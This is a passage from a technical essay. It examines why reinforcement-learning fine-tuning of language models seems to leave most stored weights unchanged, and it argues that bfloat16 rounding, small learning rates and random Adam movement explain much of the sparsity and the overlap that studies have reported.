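Random movement also accounts for the 8% of weights that changed during training and later returned to their starting values. Steady movement would produce no returns, but a randomly moving weight that has just crossed the edge of its cell is about as likely to go back as to keep going. For weights with magnitudes like Qwen2.5-7B's, checked at 21 points in training, the random-movement model predicts that roughly 9% would change and return. It also predicts that about two thirds would look the same at every checkpoint even though all the weights had been moving, which is close to the 72%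 that Mukherjee and colleagues counted as never updated.

The random model fits the levelling off near 80% less well. It predicts that 92% of the weights would be unchanged after a tenth of the run, 82% after half and 76% at the end. That slowdown could look like a plateau on a graph, but sparsity would fall to about 67% if training ran twice as long. A longer run would show whether sparsity keeps falling or has reached a true plateau, which would need another cause, such as a falling learning rate or gradients that tend to push weights back.

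#### ProRL

ProRL's low sparsity is consistent with what the random model predicts for long training. At η = 10⁻⁶, 3,000 updates would leave 68% of the starting model's weights unchanged, far more than the 38.4% that Zhu and colleagues measured. About 6,000 updates at η = 2 × 10⁻⁶ would reach the measured level. ProRL ran for more than 3,000 steps, so 6,000 updates is plausible, since a step can contain several updates (Zhu and colleagues' own recipe makes four).

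The result is harder to reconcile with a fixed subnetwork of 5% to 30% of the model, because more than 60% of the weights changed. Zhu and colleagues also found that the share of changed weights was still growing between 240 and 1,200 updates in their own run from the same starting model.

#### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The random model fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero worst. For 8,000 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it predicts sparsity between 27% and 54% for the three weight distributions above, but the observed sparsity is 86%. To predict 86%, it would need a learning rate between about 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or a median weight of about 0.1, several times larger than in those distributions. The gap would be wider if each step included more than one update.

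The measurement may explain part of the gap in two ways, though neither has been tested. The wide tolerance behind the 86.0% hides some changes in small weights. DeepSeek also distributes both the starting model and R1-Zero in FP8, so rounding may have been coarser than in bfloat16, although Mukherjee and colleagues describe all their models as bfloat16.

The weights may also have actually moved less than independent gradients would move them. Miahi and Belilovsky's experiment with master weights suggests that they did. At their learning rate, the random model predicts that about 1.5% to 2% of the bfloat16 values in Qwen2.5-1.5B should change at each step once training is well under way. They measured less than 0.6%. One possible reason is that a weight's gradients are usually small with occasional large bursts, which would keep Adam's average of squared gradients high and most steps small.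 Successive gradients may also partly cancel each other.

Independence is therefore the model's most doubtful assumption. The weights would move further than predicted if the gradients had any consistent direction, and less far if they reversed. The other assumptions are easier to assess. A falling learning rate reduces the movement, which can be included by replacing η√N with the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates. Weight decay hardly matters, since 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a typical decay strength of 0.01 would shrink a weight by only 0.008%.

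The most direct test would be to save the float32 master weights at several points in a long run and measure their distance from the initial weights. If the distance doubles when the number of steps quadruples, the weights are moving like independent noise. If the distance also quadruples, they are moving steadily, and if it stops growing, something is limiting their movement.

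## Why does supervised fine-tuning look dense in the same number format?

Rounding alone can't explain why reinforcement learning looks sparse, because developers also store supervised models in bfloat16, and most of the weights in those models change. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 3 × 10⁻⁵ before its stored value changes, whichever loss function produced the gradient. Supervised training changes more stored values, so it must move the weights further. Higher learning rates and longer runs are likely reasons, and steadier gradients may be another. Training on text unlike the model's own answers could make the gradients steadier, but the best-known experiments on this point don't report their learning rates.

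### How far the weights move

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reports the share of unchanged weights and the size of the change for 13 pairs of models. It measures size as the length of the change vector divided by the length of the original weight vector. The last column below is an illustration, not a published result. It gives the share of weights that would stay unchanged if every weight moved at random and the total change had the measured length.

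| Training | Size of change | Unchanged | Expected from random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math, offline distillation | 11.9% | 3.1% | 2% |
| R1-Qwen, SFT (DeepScaleR comparison) | 0.83% | 26.6% | 21% |
| R1-Qwen, SFT (JustRL comparison) | 0.72% | 29.0% | 24% |
| R1-Qwen, reinforcement learning (JustRL) | 0.50% | 34.7% | 33% |
| R1-Qwen, on-policy distillation (JustRL teacher) | 0.12% | 69.8% | 74% |
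| R1-Qwen, reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 0.073% | 77.9% | 83% |
| R1-Qwen, on-policy distillation (DeepScaleR teacher) | 0.049% | 83.0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reinforcement learning | 0.039% | 88.0% | 91% |

(R1-Qwen is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepScaleR and JustRL are two models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning.)

The share of unchanged weights is much more closely related to the size of the change than to the training method. JustRL used reinforcement learning, yet it changed almost as many weights as the supervised runs. The estimate is within six percentage points of the count in every row. This is a weak test because the size and the count come from the same rounded files, but it shows that the count can be estimated from the size without assuming a special rule about which weights may change.

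(For DeepScaleR, Zhu and colleagues found only 53.8% unchanged. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* rounds both models to bfloat16 before comparing them. If one of the files Zhu's team compared was in float32, their 0.1% rule would have counted changes too small for bfloat16, which may explain the difference.)

Supervised models don't seem to move further simply because they learn more. Zhu and colleagues include two models that another group trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. The two perform about equally well at mathematics, but 18.8% of the weights stayed unchanged in the SFT model, compared with 68.3% in the reinforcement learning model. If the weights moved randomly, these shares would mean that the SFT model moved six times as far.

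### Learning rates and step counts

Piskorz and colleagues collected the learning rates behind the checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. The table shows most of these rates, giving the peak where the rate varied during training. The shares of unchanged weights come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who used a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁸ for the other methods.

| Method | Model | Learning rate | Unchanged |
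|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Eurus 2 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% to 15% |
| SFT | Tulu 3 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8% |
| SFT | Tulu 3 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6% to 15% |
| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO-beta | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 73.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.1% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.5% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.0% |
| PRIME | Eurus 2 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 75.3% |
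| KTO | Eurus 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.8% |

The median learning rate for the supervised stages is 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the others. For Eurus 2, the supervised rate was 40 times the PRIME rate.

Under the random-movement estimate, about 58% of weights near 0.01 would have a new stored value after 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, compared with about 96% at 10⁻⁵. For whole models with the weight sizes used earlier, this tenfold increase would lower the unchanged share from 41–68% to 5–12%. That is close to the 6–15% measured after SFT, so the learning rate alone could explain much of the difference between SFT and RL. Since random movement grows only with the square root of the number of steps, raising the rate tenfold has the same effect as training a hundred times as long.

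Step counts are harder to compare because neither team lists them for the supervised stages, but the Tulu 3 8B figures allow a rough check. For the unchanged share to fall from 76.0% to 6.8%, random movement would have to be about 25 times as large in the supervised stage as in the DPO stage. The learning rate accounts for a factor of 10. Six times as many steps would account for the remaining factor of 2.5, and that is plausible because supervised datasets are often much larger than sets of preference pairs. The 70-billion-weight model would have needed a longer run. If its weights were about as large as those of Qwen2.5-7B, random movement at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 7,500 steps to bring the unchanged share down to 15%.

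ORPO doesn't fit this account. Its learning rate was higher than that of either Tulu supervised stage, yet 73.2% of its weights stayed the same. A short run can't explain this if the optimizer kept float32 master weights, because random movement at 8 × 10⁻⁶ would change 26.8% of the weights within about five full-rate steps, even in a model with weights as large as those of Qwen2.5-7B. The developers may have trained with bfloat16 weights and no master copy. The larger weights would then never have moved, because a full-sized step at this rate can't change a stored weight larger than about 0.004. Alternatively, the weights may have kept reversing direction and stayed much closer to their starting points than random steps would leave them.

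### Gradients that keep pointing the same way

Two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps can still move the weights by very different amounts. Suppose a weight's gradient has an average μ and varies around it with standard deviation σ, and let ρ = μ/σ be small. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, so after N steps the weight has moved by roughly

steady part: ηρN

random part: η√N

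The steady part is larger when ρ exceeds 1/√N. For 3,000 steps, this threshold is 0.018, which means an average gradient just under 2% of the noise. With ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the steady part is 3 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the distance a weight of 0.01 needs to move. Nearly every weight of that size would then change, instead of 58% of them. A small but consistent average gradient could therefore make a run look dense even at a learning rate typical of reinforcement learning.

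We might expect gradients to be steadier in supervised training than in GRPO. Every supervised example pushes the model towards the given text, and the examples often share a style or format that the model doesn't yet have. GRPO makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so their effects on a weight partly cancel. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the group contributes nothing.

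The evidence so far is indirect. *Sparsity Curse* measured how similar the weight changes of different models are, layer by layer, and describes supervised models, but not reinforcement learning models, as converging along shared directions. Independent noise would produce almost no similarity, so the finding suggests that weight changes have a larger steady component in SFT than in reinforcement learning. However, the similarity may also arise because developers trained the supervised models on similar data.

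*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) made a closer comparison, using the same learning rate, the same amount of data and one pass over it for both methods. The supervised run still moved the weights much further. If both runs used Adam, the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. But the runs may have taken different numbers of optimizer steps, because reinforcement learning produces several answers to each prompt and a program can divide them into any number of updates.

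### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparsity to training data close to the model's own output, an idea to which Shenfeld and colleagues give a precise form. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. If someone samples its answers and keeps only the correct ones, the result is, of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the one closest to the model in KL divergence. The distance is

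KL = −log p

This is 0.69 for a model that is right half the time and 2.3 for one that is right a tenth of the time. Text from another author can be much further away because the differences add up over the length of an answer. If the log probability of each word in a 400-word answer is on average 0.5 lower than that of the model's own choice, the total difference is 200.

This distance is measured on the model's outputs, though, not its weights. Adam's steps don't shrink when the gradient does, so familiar data can't keep the weights in place just by producing small gradients. It could do so by making the gradients' direction less consistent, since a model that already fits its data has little left to learn and its gradients are mostly noise.

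#### The experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues found 91.2% of weights unchanged after supervised training on the model's own correct answers. They found 69.4% unchanged in a model trained with RAFT++, which repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and supervised training.

Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned from their own filtered answers, but random movement would have to be nearly four times as large in the RAFT++ run to produce its 69.4% rather than 91.2%. Something besides the source of the data must have differed, such as the learning rate or the length of training. Mukherjee's team gives no learning rates for these comparisons, so we can't tell whether the 91.2% reflects familiar data or a short run with a low learning rate.

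Their evidence from the opposite case, DPO on unfamiliar data, is weaker. Their table gives 7.7% of weights unchanged for Zephyr 7B, but the text gives 6.8%, the table's figure for two other runs. They describe this run as DPO without a supervised stage first, but they don't name the starting checkpoint, and as noted earlier, the figure may include changes from Zephyr's supervised stage.

On-policy distillation provides better evidence because its feedback is as detailed as that of supervised training. In the DeepScaleR comparison above, the supervised change was 17 times as long as the distillation change. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* also found that distillation left more weights unchanged than supervised training did under every counting rule tested, including exact equality. Attributing this difference to the data would require knowing that the two runs used the same learning rate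 and number of steps.

#### A matched test, with a possible blind spot

Piskorz and colleagues did control these settings in the distillation experiments described earlier, training every student for 150 steps. The learning rate affected sparsity far more than the source of the text did. Sparsity barely changed when they generated the text from mixtures of the two models, or from exaggerated versions that favoured words only one of them would choose. When they increased the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, the share of unchanged weights fell roughly linearly.

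The percentages suggest that the students may have had no float32 master weights, which would weaken this apparently strong evidence against the data explanation. Without them, the critical-size rule would leave about 89% of weights unchanged at 10⁻⁵ and 48% at 5 × 10⁻⁵, using the weight sizes of Llama-3.2-3B as a stand-in for those of the smaller Llama student. The measured ranges were 85.3% to 89.6% and 51.9% to 60.0%. With master weights, random movement would have left only about 25% and 5% unchanged. The critical-size rule also predicts the nearly straight decline.

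If the students did train this way, the learning rate was bound to have the largest effect on the count. Rounding would have erased small steps before they could add up, so steadier gradients would have had little chance to affect it. The experiment would still show that the source of the text hardly affects the size of single steps, but it couldn't rule out an effect that builds up over many steps.

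### Penalties and clipping

The KL penalty and gradient clipping both limit how much a model changes, but neither seems to explain the small changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost the same sparsity with the penalty (69.8%) as without it (68.8%), and they report that clipping made little difference. SimPO, which has no KL penalty, also leaves most weights unchanged.

The clipping result is expected with Adam, because its steps don't depend on the overall scale of the gradients. Clipping matters only when it shrinks some gradients much more than others. In Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments, the gradient exceeded the clipping limit throughout training, yet the learning rate remained the main influence on sparsity after they removed the limit.

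The KL penalty has little effect at first, because its gradient is zero when the model is identical to the starting model. The penalty grows as the model moves away, but a typical reinforcement learning run may not move the model far enough for it to matter.

### Why reinforcement learning uses small steps

If the learning rate explains much of the contrast, the next question is why developers choose lower rates for reinforcement learning. The main practical reason is stability. A supervised model that takes a bad step still sees good examples in the next batch, but a reinforcement learning model writes its own training data, so a bad step can make the next batch worse. Miahi and Belilovsky, whose GRPO runs became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, note that the rates that work are also the ones that produce high sparsity. (Shenfeld's team, however, used higher rates successfully.)

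Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason as well, which they call Gate I. It links a limit on how far one step changes the model's outputs to a limit on how far it moves the weights. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the new model and the old one is approximately

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in each direction. Suppose the divergence is at most K, and that F gives every direction the step can take a sensitivity of at least μ. Then ΔᵀFΔ is at least μ‖Δ‖², and it follows that

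‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

A step that hardly changes the outputs must therefore be short, unless it moves in directions that hardly affect them. Large models probably have many such directions. If a step can move along them, μ is close to zero and the bound allows very large changes. Zhu's team assumes that μ is positive for the directions training moves in, but doesn't measure it.

To explain why K should be small in reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues treat each step as fitting the model to a reweighted version of its own answers. The probability of an answer with reward R is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. They prove that the step changes the outputs by no more than about the distance to this reweighted distribution. The proof assumes that the distance is small, that the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, and that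 the step finds the best possible fit, although a real optimizer step goes only part of the way.

Many recipes set β to zero, including the one Zhu's team used. For these, they rely on the clipping of probability ratios in PPO and its relatives. If no word's probability changes by more than a factor of 1 ± ε, then

KL ≤ (average answer length) × max(−log(1 − ε), log(1 + ε))

With ε = 0.2 and answers of 1,000 words, the limit is 223, far too loose to explain small weight changes. A tighter limit, proportional to ε², applies only when the steps are already small. Real clipping is also weaker than the proof assumes. It removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has left the allowed range, but other parts of the gradient can still push it there. In one of the paper's runs without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily but did not grow uncontrollably.

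Gate I explains why developers choose small learning rates better than it explains sparsity. With Adam, the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate, whatever the loss function. Δ appears twice in the KL formula, so a step ten times as long changes the outputs about a hundred times as much by that measure. The same formula applies to supervised training, but supervised training can use larger steps because its examples don't depend on the current model.

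Supervised training can also look sparse if its updates are limited. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026), a study of models that control robots, compares ordinary SFT with a version that limits updates by reweighting the training examples. The limited version left most weights within 0.1% of their original values, as reinforcement learning did, while ordinary SFT changed most of them. The paper presents this as a correlation, but the result fits the view that the size of the updates matters more than whether the model learns from rewards.

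### What a matched comparison would need

None of these studies compares SFT with reinforcement learning at the same learning rate, number of steps and precision while counting the changed weights. Shenfeld and colleagues came close. They trained the same Qwen model with both methods, and their SFT learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, covered the whole range they used for reinforcement learning. For a robot model, they used the same training configuration for both methods. They don't report sparsity, but anyone with the saved models could count the changed weights without further training.

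A new experiment could separate the causes by fine-tuning one bfloat16 checkpoint in three ways. The first run would use GRPO. The second would use SFT on correct answers sampled from the current model at each step, and the third would use SFT on another model's correct answers to the same prompts. All three would keep float32 master weights and use the same Adam settings, batch size, learning rate schedule and number of optimizer steps. Running all three at both 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ would show the effect of the learning rate.

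If learning rate and length explain the contrast, the three runs at each rate should leave similar shares of weights unchanged. If unfamiliar data matter, the third run should change more weights than the second. A difference between the first and second would point to the loss function, including GRPO's use of wrong answers. The float32 copies would show whether the weights in the third run move steadily while those in the others wander. The researchers would also have to report accuracy, because GRPO may fail at the higher rate and SFT may learn very little at the lower one.

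## Do the positions of the changed weights show a real preference of reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning probably has some preference for certain weights, but a much weaker one than the published overlap figures suggest. Runs that start from the same model tend to change the same stored weights, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model steers training towards certain places. But rounding alone would produce much of this pattern, because it keeps changes to small weights and erases changes to large ones, and all runs from one model start with the same small and large weights. Some of the other evidence doesn't depend on which stored values changed, but reinforcement learning also moves the weights a shorter distance, which explains a good part of that evidence.

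### How a pretrained model might steer training

In the Three-Gate Theory, Gate I limits how far one step can change the model's outputs, and Gate II determines where the step goes. A pretrained weight matrix has a few strong directions with large singular values. Some changes to the matrix alter the outputs sharply (high curvature), and others barely alter them (low curvature). Zhu and colleagues argue that a step with a limited effect on the outputs will tend to follow low-curvature directions and leave the strong directions intact. Gate III is rounding, which hides the small changes elsewhere.

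The mathematics behind Gate II supports only part of this. It starts from a limit on the length of the change ΔW to a matrix W, and then applies two standard results:

|σₖ(W + ΔW) − σₖ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖

sin(rotation of the top k directions) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

Here σₖ is the k-th largest singular value. Both limits depend on the size of ΔW, not its direction, so a change entirely along the strongest direction satisfies them as well as one that avoids it. They prove that small changes preserve a matrix's structure, but experiments are needed to test whether training steers away from the strong directions.

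### Overlap between runs

Zhu and colleagues compared five models that other teams had trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. They made an update mask for each and measured how well the masks agreed in the 13th block of the network. Their measure, the Jaccard overlap, is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. If the runs change shares p and q of the weights at random, the expected value is

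pq / (p + q − pq)

The measured overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues had found a similar result with a different measure, the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in the other. For two DPO runs that differed only in random seed, this share was 60.5%, compared with 36.7% expected by chance.

Both baselines assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which is false in bfloat16. Suppose half of a model's weights are small and change with probability 0.8, while the other half are large and change with probability 0.2. Each run changes half of the weights. If two runs are otherwise independent, the expected results are

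changed in both: ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34

changed in at least one: 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.66

The Jaccard overlap is 0.34/0.66, or 0.52, while the uniform baseline predicts 0.33. The excess comes entirely from weight size, and neither run has any other preference. (This example and the estimates below are illustrations, not published results.)

A fair baseline would therefore compare weights of similar size. One could sort the weights into groups by magnitude, measure the share that changed in each group and run, and add up the overlap expected within the groups:

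expected number changed in both = Σ n_b p_b q_b

where group b has n_b weights, and the two runs changed shares p_b and q_b of them. This needs only the published model files. No such comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026.

The random-movement model from earlier, with bell-curve weights and independent movements in each run, gives a rough idea of the answer. If half the spacing is a fixed fraction of the weight, and each run changes a share D of the weights, the share U that changes in at least one of two runs is

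U = 1 − (2/π) arcsin(cos²(πD/2))

and the Jaccard overlap is (2D − U)/U. For D = 0.6, U is 0.775 and the overlap is 0.55, against 0.43 for the uniform baseline. The last column below applies the formula to each type of matrix, taking D from the published baseline.

| Matrix | Measured overlap | Uniform baseline | Estimate from weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query | 0.580 | 0.430 | 0.55 |
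| Attention, key | 0.580 | 0.413 | 0.54 |
| Attention, value | 0.597 | 0.467 | 0.57 |
| Attention, output | 0.552 | 0.373 | 0.52 |
| MLP, down | 0.585 | 0.453 | 0.56 |
| MLP, up | 0.578 | 0.443 | 0.56 |
| MLP, gate | 0.575 | 0.437 | 0.55 |

Weight size alone accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the measured overlap and the uniform baseline. Using the exact spacing, and allowing for differences in how many weights each run changed, alters the estimates by less than 0.01.

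The same approach works for the comparisons by Mukherjee and colleagues. These estimates use the exact spacing and the 10⁻⁵ tolerance. They use the weight sizes of Llama-3.2-3B in place of the Tulu model's, and those of Qwen2.5-7B in place of Eurus 2's.

| What differed between the runs | Measured overlap | Uniform baseline | Estimate from weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 59% |
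| Data, as a share of the first run's changes | 26.7% | 14.6% | 29% |
| Data, as a share of the second run's changes | 67.1% | 36.7% | 72% |
| Seed, data and algorithm, first run | 59.1% | 23.0% | 55% |
| Seed, data and algorithm, second run | 33.2% | 12.9% | 31% |

The estimates are within about five points of the measurements, some too high and others too low. That leaves little for a transferable subnetwork to explain. The agreement isn't proof, because real weights don't follow a perfect bell curve and real gradients aren't independent noise. The small excess that remains in the first table could come from a real preference. It could also come from weight size, since a matrix whose rows differ in scale has a wider mix of small and large weights than the formula assumes.

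*Sparsity Curse* reports that the weight changes in reinforcement learning models lack shared directions. Two runs can change the same weights but push them in unrelated directions, as one would expect if weight size determined which changes were visible.

#### Stripes

The changed weights also form stripes. Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of the five runs had changed each weight and found horizontal stripes in the query, key and value matrices and vertical stripes in the output matrix. Within a single run, the same rows stood out after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates, even as the number of changed weights grew. Models from the Llama and Mistral families showed similar stripes.

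These maps rule out changes scattered evenly over each matrix, but a row whose weights are smaller than average would also look like a stripe. That stripe would stay in place throughout training, because reinforcement learning hardly alters the magnitudes of the weights. A map of the original magnitudes beside the map of changes would show how many stripes are rows or columns of small weights.

### The rotation test

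The most ambitious experiment changes the model's weights without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, the value matrix V feeds into the output matrix O. Zhu and colleagues multiplied both by a rotation R:

V′ = VR and O′ = OR

Their product in the layer is V′O′ᵀ = VRRᵀOᵀ = VOᵀ, because a rotation multiplied by its transpose is the identity matrix. The individual weights are all different, but the layer's output is the same. The team also shuffled the order of the attention heads, which leaves the output unchanged too.

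They rotated and shuffled layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base, rotated layer 25, trained the altered model with reinforcement learning, and compared its update mask with that of an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. They call this strong causal evidence that the model's geometry is the source of the bias. *Why RL Updates Look Sparse* goes further, describing the interventions as "proving" it.

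But weight size would also explain this result. Each weight in a rotated matrix is a mixture of many original weights. A position that held a small weight may now hold a large one, so changes survive rounding in different places. Shuffling the heads moves the small weights along with them. The test shows that the overlap depends on the values at those positions and not, for example, on a quirk of the training software that favours particular rows. It can't show whether the overlap depends on the geometry of the whole matrix or the size of each weight.

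Further analysis of the existing runs could better separate the two explanations. After a shuffle, both explanations predict that matching each weight to its original position will restore the overlap. After a rotation, one can sort the new weights by size and calculate how much overlap size alone predicts. Any overlap beyond that would suggest that something other than size is involved. Comparing the float32 changes after rotating them back would also help, although Adam rescales each weight separately and so behaves differently in rotated coordinates.

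### Do the changes avoid principal weights?

Zhu and colleagues use the principal weights of a matrix, the largest entries in its low-rank approximation, as a stand-in for high-curvature directions, because measuring curvature on long reasoning answers would take too much computation. In their models, the changed weights included fewer principal weights and more small weights than a random selection would.

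This is again hard to separate from weight size. An entry that is large in the low-rank approximation is usually large in the full matrix too, so it needs a larger change to register. Suppose each weight is the sum of its low-rank part and a remainder, both drawn from independent bell curves of equal width, and the principal weights are the half with the largest low-rank parts. Among weights very close to zero, only 34% would be principal. A run that changed only the smallest weights would therefore appear to avoid principal weights strongly, even if the matrix's structure had no influence on which weights changed.

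In one check, the team removed the small weights from the principal set and found that the overlap with the changes fell further. They interpret this as stronger avoidance of principal weights, but the remaining weights are larger on average, and rounding hides more changes in larger weights. The informative comparison would be between principal and non-principal weights of the same size.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret because a dense update can't avoid any large set of weights. The supervised training behind R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B changed 97% of all weights. If half of the weights are principal, they must make up between 48% and 52% of the changed weights. A dense update will therefore appear to avoid principal weights less than a sparse update does, regardless of any bias in the training method.

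### Evidence from whole matrices

Singular values can be used to compare weights before and after training without an update mask. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the singular values of the weight matrices almost identical and rotated the leading directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The pattern held in models trained for agent tasks, such as searching the web or fixing software, and in models trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO. It also held for the two Qwen3-14B models that perform about equally well at mathematics.

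However, supervised training moved the weights much farther than reinforcement learning did. In Shiromani's measurements of Olmo 3, supervised stages changed the weights by 15% to 16% of their length, while reinforcement learning from the base model changed them by 0.06% to 0.15%, at least 100 times less. *GRRR* (2026), a study of how post-training reshapes weight matrices, likewise found that when reinforcement learning follows a supervised stage, the supervised stage accounts for nearly all the total change. In the Qwen3-14B pair, the supervised model moved about six times as far by the earlier estimate.

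With changes this small, a stable set of singular values is no surprise. To a first approximation, each one changes by

change in σᵢ ≈ uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the left and right directions that belong to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million pairs of left and right directions, of which only 4,096 are matching pairs. A random change puts just one part in 4,096 of its squared length into the matching pairs, so it too hardly moves the singular values.

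Altaf tested a related measure, the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses. In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the real change and a random change of equal size both altered the effective rank by at most 0.5%. The random changes altered it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones, so the real changes have some structure that preserves the spectrum. But a random change cut one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to about 5%, so a nearly unchanged spectrum is weak evidence that training has preserved the model's abilities.

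Comparing the two methods fairly would require supervised and reinforcement learning checkpoints that are equally far from the starting model, or a random change of matching size for each. Rounding matters less for these measures than for masks because it mostly adds many weak directions, but it can still obscure a very small update. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2, Altaf found that only 3% of the directions in the weight change were stronger than the simulated rounding error.

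The claim that reinforcement learning and supervised training work in separate regions also depends on the order of training. *GRRR* finds that when reinforcement learning follows supervised training, the rotations from the two stages are almost at right angles. The changes are substantially more aligned when the two methods start separately from the same base model.

#### Curvature measured directly

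Later work measured the curvature that principal weights were meant to represent, and the results conflict with Gate II. Shiromani calculated how strongly a weight change affects the model's outputs, compared with random changes of the same length:

leverage = ΔᵀFΔ / (average of the same quantity for random changes)

F is again the Fisher information matrix. A leverage of 1 means that a change has no more effect than a random change of the same size. Leverage was about 5 for supervised stages and 388 to 1,508 for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the reinforcement learning updates did not settle into low-curvature directions.

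Leverage falls as supervised training moves the weights further, so the gap between the methods shrinks when they are compared at equal distances. At those distances, the released reinforcement learning models still had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of a supervised run on a model of similar size, which does not support the idea that reinforcement learning takes the flatter route.

Shiromani also tested whether the largest changes fall on the most sensitive individual weights. The reinforcement learning stages scored between 1.1 and 2.0, where 1 means no tendency either way. Most of the leverage came instead from how the changes combine across weights, which an update mask can't show. Training with bfloat16 weights and no master copy also produced an association between large changes and sensitive weights that float32 training lacked. Rounding alone can therefore create an apparent preference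 for certain weights.

*Steepest Paths First* suggests that the answer depends on the stage of training. The study trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO and separated the part of the weight change along six directions with very high curvature from the rest. After 40 steps, the part along the six directions alone reproduced about 60% of the gain in accuracy. Moving the original model along only the steepest direction, without reinforcement learning, raised its accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, although the team used a trained checkpoint to decide how far to move it. After about step 20, learning shifted to more diffuse changes outside the six directions.

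This helps reconcile the curvature results with the masks. In the first step, the six steep directions held only about 0.01% of the squared weight change, yet they affected answer length more than half as much as all the other directions combined. So nearly all of the movement in a training run can be in flat directions while much of the early benefit comes from steep ones. A map of changed weights would mostly show the movement in flat directions.

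### Training only some of the weights

If reinforcement learning needs particular weights, freezing the others should do little harm. Zhu and colleagues tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by choosing sets of weights in advance and training only those. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of linear-layer weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
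|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both points, about 1.5 points below training the other half. The KL divergence from the starting model also rose slowly in that run, while the run that trained small or non-principal weights closely followed the full run. This comparison is better evidence than an overlap count because it tests whether the choice of weights affects learning.

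The differences are modest, though, and the tables give one score per setting, with no repeated runs. Scores on individual benchmarks changed a good deal during training. Between 320 and 500 steps, the random selection gained 4.4 points on the AMC 2023 competition problems, while the non-principal selection lost 0.9. At 320 steps, training only the small weights scored slightly better than training a larger set that included them. Differences of one or two points between selections are not convincing without runs from several seeds.

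Rounding could also explain the principal-only result. These runs computed with bfloat16 weights, and principal weights tend to be large. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.03 needs about 61 full-sized updates in one direction before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.003 needs only eight. A model that trains only its larger weights will therefore generate answers that barely reflect its updates at first, so its KL divergence will rise slowly and its learning may lag. If rounding is the cause, the gap between the principal and non-principal runs should shrink when both compute in float32.

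*What Should We Freeze?* (2026) comes closest to such a check. It used stochastic rounding, which removes the systematic loss of small updates, and compared freezing large weights with freezing the same number at random. The difference in how well the model retained its abilities was +0.009 ± 0.018 in one setting and −0.017 ± 0.014 in the other, and both are too small to favour either choice. The learning rates it discusses are at least 20 times the rate Zhu's team used, so the result may not carry over to RLVR.

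#### What PiSSA does and doesn't show

Zhu and colleagues found further support in variants of LoRA such as PiSSA, which starts LoRA's low-rank change from the matrix's strongest directions. PiSSA gave no clear benefit over ordinary LoRA in reinforcement learning, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier. Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapses to forcing changes into those directions.

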